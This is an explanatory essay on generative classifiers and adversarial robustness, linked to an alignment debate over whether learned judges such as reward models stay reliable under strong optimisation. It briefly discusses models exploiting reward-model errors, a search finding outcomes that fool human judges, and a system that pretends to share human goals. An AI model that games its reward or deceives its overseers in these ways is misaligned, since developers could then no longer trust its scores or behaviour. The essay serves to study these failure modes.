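| ResNet-50 | 91.90 percent | 45.5 percent | 4.1 |
| ViT-L/32, a vision transformer | 91.92 percent | 55.2 percent | 15.3 |
| Diffusion classifier | 90.30 percent | 53.7 percent | 415,056 |
| Visual autoregressive classifier, improved version | 89.32 percent | 34.0 percent | 4,649 |
| Normalising flow | 51.12 percent | 14.6 percent | 9.2 |

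The diffusion classifier did better on sketches than most of the ordinary networks, and the two other generative classifiers did worse. Chen, Inouye and Gao conclude that the robustness probably comes from denoising rather than from the generative objective. The gap of almost 20 points between the diffusion and autoregressive classifiers is too large to be chance, even with ten sketches per class, but the models also differ in architecture and in how they represent an image, which could also explain the gap. A second classifier, built from a fast relative of diffusion models that also learns from noisy images, scored only 3.9 percent on sketches. It also scored only 50.30 percent on ordinary photographs, so its result is weak evidence for or against the denoising explanation.

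The autoregressive classifier's tokens were unstable. Adding a little random noise to the image's internal representation left the decoded picture looking almost the same but altered 69 percent of the tokens, which changed the likelihood. Summing the likelihood over several noisy copies raised accuracy from 83.30 to 88.26 percent on photographs and from 36.0 to 40.4 percent on sketches. Extra training also raised the likelihood of each image under its own label and lowered it under a wrong one, to address the problem that Fetaya and colleagues had identified. This improved accuracy on photographs but slightly reduced it on sketches.

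None of these tests involved an attacker. A classifier can correctly classify a drawing of a heron, which differs from a photograph in nearly every pixel, and still fail on an adversarial example. Even ImageNet-A, which researchers call a set of "natural adversarial examples", consists of unaltered photographs that ordinary networks often misclassify. The diffusion classifier classified 16.2 percent of them correctly, compared with 2.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 21.7 percent for the best vision transformer.

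Relying less on shortcuts may not make a classifier resist attack. Shortcuts are patterns, such as a typical background, that go with a class in the training data but not in general. Chen, Inouye and Gao cite 2024 work in which diffusion classifiers relied less on shortcuts than ordinary networks did. But a background is usually visible and covers much of the image, so a classifier that ignores it might still rely on the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

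A direct test would be to attack the autoregressive classifier with small pixel changes, with and without summing the likelihood over noisy copies of the image. If robustness depends on denoising during training, the classifier should be fragile in both cases. If smoothing the likelihood is enough, summing over noisy copies should make the classifier more robust. The attack would have to be adaptive, because converting the image to discrete tokens blocks the gradient, as rounding an autoencoder's code does.

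## What a good generator shows about a learned judge

A diffusion model can generate convincing photographs and still misclassify many images under attack. This difference between generating and judging is central to a dispute in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. The dispute is over whether networks' success in learning to produce realistic faces is a reason to expect them to learn human values equally well.

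### Faces with noses

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that it is. She is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile, meaning that a description of what people want may lead to a worthless future if it leaves out a single component. For example, an AI that valued good experiences but had no notion of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever.

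Grace replies that this shows only what happens when a component is missing. A face without a nose looks wrong too, but networks trained on photographs of faces don't leave out noses. Almost none of the generated portraits on one website were obviously malformed, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. A person listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but she expects a network trained on many examples to make much smaller errors.

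Small errors in an AI's learned values might be acceptable, because people's values differ too, and an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, on average, than leaving the future to some other person. Grace thinks the errors could be larger if there were too few training examples, or if training accidentally produced a system that has other goals and pretends to share ours. The faces are evidence only about learning from examples. Some critics add that an advanced AI would obviously know what people value, just as it would know chemistry, and that the hard part is making it act on that knowledge.

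### Typical faces and top-scoring faces

Other critics accept that networks can learn the concept of a face but think the comparison tests this unfairly. The website draws typical faces from a learned distribution, whereas a system that acted on learned values would search for the plan or outcome that its learned judge scored highest. They suggest that a fairer test would be to have the network produce the most face-like image possible.

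That request can mean two things. The website's generator is half of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator alongside a discriminator that tries to tell generated images from real ones. The generator turns random latent codes into faces, and the most probable code is all zeros. Defenders of the comparison answer with the face this code produces, which is ordinary. The critics mean the image that the discriminator or a face classifier scores highest, and they expect it to look very strange.

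They make the same point about essays. The most probable text might be one word repeated endlessly, which is useless to someone who wants an excellent essay. That person needs a measure of quality that stays reliable when something searches hard for a high score.

The two-dimensional example from earlier can be adapted to show the difference. Let x1 be the real merit of an outcome, and let x2 be something that is always 0 in the training data and does harm when it isn't. The true quality is

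x1 − |x2|

Suppose the judge has learned the score x1 + 10·x2, which is exactly right for every training example. If we draw a hundred outcomes from the data, the one with the highest score is also the best. But if a search starts at (0, 0) and moves a distance of 1 in the direction that raises the score most, it reaches about (0.10, 0.995), where the score has risen by 10 and the true quality has fallen by 0.9.

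Researchers call this over-optimisation when the judge is a reward model, a network that learns from people's ratings to predict how much they would like an output. Developers use its scores to train other models, so those models can learn to exploit any error that raises the score.

The CLIP experiment by Salvatore and colleagues also shows a score rising without any gain in quality. Their adjusted noise images scored twice as high against a caption as real photographs do, but still looked like noise. CLIP is not a reward model, though, and the experiment doesn't show quality falling, because images that start as noise can hardly get worse. Unaltered noise also scores about 0.25, not far below the 0.3 of a photograph, which suggests that the score was a crude measure of quality even before the images were adjusted.

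Training a GAN also involves a search against a judge, because the generator keeps changing to raise the discriminator's score. But the discriminator keeps learning from the generator's latest images, so training can correct its errors as the generator finds them. Critics predict that if the discriminator stopped learning while the generator continued, the images would become strange. They expect the same in reinforcement learning if a system keeps optimising against a learned judge after people stop supplying new labels. If they are right, the website's faces, which were produced with a constantly corrected judge, are little evidence of what a judge can achieve after its training ends.

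Defenders reply that Grace claimed learned models of complicated things do not leave out important parts, not that discriminators withstand attack. They say the faces support her claim, and they don't find it obvious that a safe AI needs a judge that can withstand an unlimited search.

### A generator as a restraint

One defence of the comparison is that a discriminator has too little information to produce a good picture, because it learns only the boundaries of categories and not how realistic images are distributed within them. DeepDream, an early method that adjusted images to increase a classifier's activations, produced nightmarish results for this reason. Modern generators do not work this way, and the defenders see no reason why a planning system should.

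A diffusion model can use a classifier as a guide instead. By Bayes' rule,

log p(x|y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x) − log p(y)

The generative model supplies the first term on the right, which favours realistic images, and the classifier supplies the second, which favours images of the requested kind. The last term does not depend on the image. In practice, a weight λ on the second term controls how strongly the classifier steers the generative model. The proposal is to plan the same way, with a generative model that produces plausible futures and a learned judge that steers it towards good ones.

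In the example, suppose the generative model gives x1 a standard deviation of 1 and x2 a standard deviation of 0.01, both with mean 0. If we multiply each outcome's probability by e^(λ·score), the average outcome moves from (0, 0) to

(λ, 0.001·λ)

Nearly all of the movement is now in real merit, although the judge's error about x2 is unchanged. The restraint works because the generative model correctly assigns x2 little variation. If it wrongly gave x2 a standard deviation of 0.5, the average would move to (λ, 2.5·λ), and stronger guidance would make the outcomes worse. Real models can be wrong about what is typical. Fetaya and colleagues found that a generative model of photographs assigned slightly higher probability to blends of two images than to the originals.

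Critics object that this kind of restraint gains reliability by favouring typical outcomes over better ones. An outcome with a merit of 1 is common in the example, but one with a merit of 10 is ten standard deviations from the average, and the generative model's training data contains nothing like it. They make the testable prediction that if a diffusion model were trained on every kind of image except faces, a face classifier could guide it to a good face only with great difficulty, if at all. Guidance towards faces works today because ordinary training sets contain many faces.

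They consider this limit fatal for planning, because most good futures would look strange to us now. A planner's model of the world is also imperfect, so in practice the limit would apply to plans rather than their results, and would rule out plans very different from those people have already tried.

The defenders answer that a planner can keep training its generative model on the results of its own plans, and so learn to propose new ones. They point out that people manage to plan for unusual futures. But retraining also weakens the limit that the generative model places on plans, because after a few rounds the model treats whatever the judge approved earlier as typical, including plans it approved by mistake.

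Replacing the learned judge with careful people would not be enough either. A strong enough search could find outcomes that look good to them but are not. The critics say that, for a difficult task, fooling the judges needs to be at least as hard as doing the work.

### Whether training can remove the errors

If a generative model cannot restrain the search, the judge has to have fewer errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024) quotes a 2018 exchange about whether training can achieve this. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learned, meaning special inputs from outside the training data that look typical of that data but that the network handles in a way nobody intended. He doubted that, by the time people were trying to build human-level AI, anyone would have a competitive training method that left no squiggles a powerful intelligence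 could find. He wrote that more computing power alone would not remove them.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose plans Yudkowsky was criticising, thought that classifying every perturbed image correctly probably takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them. He expected adversarial training to work with a large enough network and enough data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

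These predictions differ in scope. Christiano was writing about perturbations of natural images, while Yudkowsky had in mind anything a powerful search could find. A network could therefore withstand every small change to every photograph, as Christiano expected, and still give absurd answers on inputs far from any photograph.

Even the narrower problem remains open. One of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined still fails on 29 percent of test images when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Christiano gave no figure for how much capacity or data would be enough, so this result does not refute him.

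A reply beneath Davis's essay raises another problem with adversarial training, which needs a limit on what the attacker may do and a correct label for every altered input. With photographs, researchers assume that a small change doesn't affect the label. Nobody has a comparable rule for judging how good a possible future is. People could label altered cases one at a time, but this would be slow, and their judgment may also be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

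### Perturbations that change what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether people have such weaknesses. They used four versions of ResNet-50, one trained ordinarily and three trained adversarially against changes of length 1, 3 or 10. They perturbed photographs of animals to change each network's answer, then showed the results to 119 people online. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the viewer then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or crab.

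In the main comparisons, the perturbations were at most 30 long. The typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130, and random changes of up to 30 do not affect people's answers. But 30 is ten times the length that the middle adversarially trained network had learned to withstand. A perturbation of length 30 spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values changes each by about 0.077, or 20 of the 255 brightness steps, so these perturbations are much larger than the invisible ones that fool ordinary classifiers.

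Perturbations made against the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Those made against the network trained at length 3 changed the category people reported about 90 percent of the time, but someone who could make out nothing and guessed among nine categories would also miss the original one 89 percent of the time. Better evidence comes from perturbations aimed at a chosen category, which people picked 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Blending in a real image of the target category, within the same limit, had no measurable effect.

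The results held up well in other conditions. The rate was 51 percent for photographs of the same animals from another source and 55 percent for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. In a follow-up to the experiment with no chosen category, varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

More adversarial training was not always better. The network trained at length 1 was much less effective at changing people's answers, and the one trained at length 10 needed somewhat larger changes than the one trained at length 3.

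Davis, who says he is not an expert, takes the result as a clue that the squiggles can be removed. An attack on a network that responds to images roughly as people do has to change what people see. But the agreement is incomplete. Gaziv and colleagues report that perturbations typically had to be about twice as strong to affect people as often as they affected a second, similarly trained network. Many perturbations of intermediate strength must therefore change the network's answer but not a person's, and these are adversarial examples in the ordinary sense.

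It is also unclear whether the people were making mistakes. If the perturbation adds a cat's features to a picture of a dog, someone who answers "cat" may be describing the altered picture correctly, and the person and the network agree on the boundary between the categories. But if the picture is still recognisably a dog, people share some of the network's weakness, and a judge trained on their labels could learn it too. The experiment recorded only which button people pressed, so it does not distinguish between these cases.

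Gaziv and colleagues also started from random noise, which comes closer to the critics' request for the most face-like image. People chose the target category 70 percent of the time, the highest rate of all, but they had to pick one of nine animals, so a hint of fur or feathers could decide the answer. For some categories, the pictures were often unconvincing. When Salvatore and colleagues searched from noise, they rarely produced anything recognisable, probably because they stopped as soon as the network was confident, while Gaziv and colleagues kept going up to a fixed length.

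A search against an adversarially trained judge can produce something that people recognise as the target. The experiment covers nine familiar categories, and it changes photographs only within a fixed distance of the original. A system that searched over plans would not have to stay near a plan already known to be good.

### From images to values

Salvatore and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from classifiers. They found that more robust networks tended to have lower-dimensional class regions, and they infer that nobody will solve adversarial examples without reducing those regions to the dimension of human concepts. The correlation does not show that low dimension is necessary.

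They then extend the argument to alignment, describing adversarial examples as a warm-up problem because both require good behaviour over an exponentially large set of inputs. They warn that aligning an AI with human values may be even harder. They also think exponentially many nonsense texts would probably make a language model predict any given next word with high probability. None of these claims follows from the measurements, which cover image classifiers and CLIP and involve no goals, values or choices between actions.

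The number of bad inputs also matters less than how a system reaches them. A generator that samples typical faces may never produce one of the noise images that a classifier labels as a cat with high confidence, even if many such images exist. A search for the highest score can reach them easily, because it follows the same gradient that Salvatore and colleagues used to find them.
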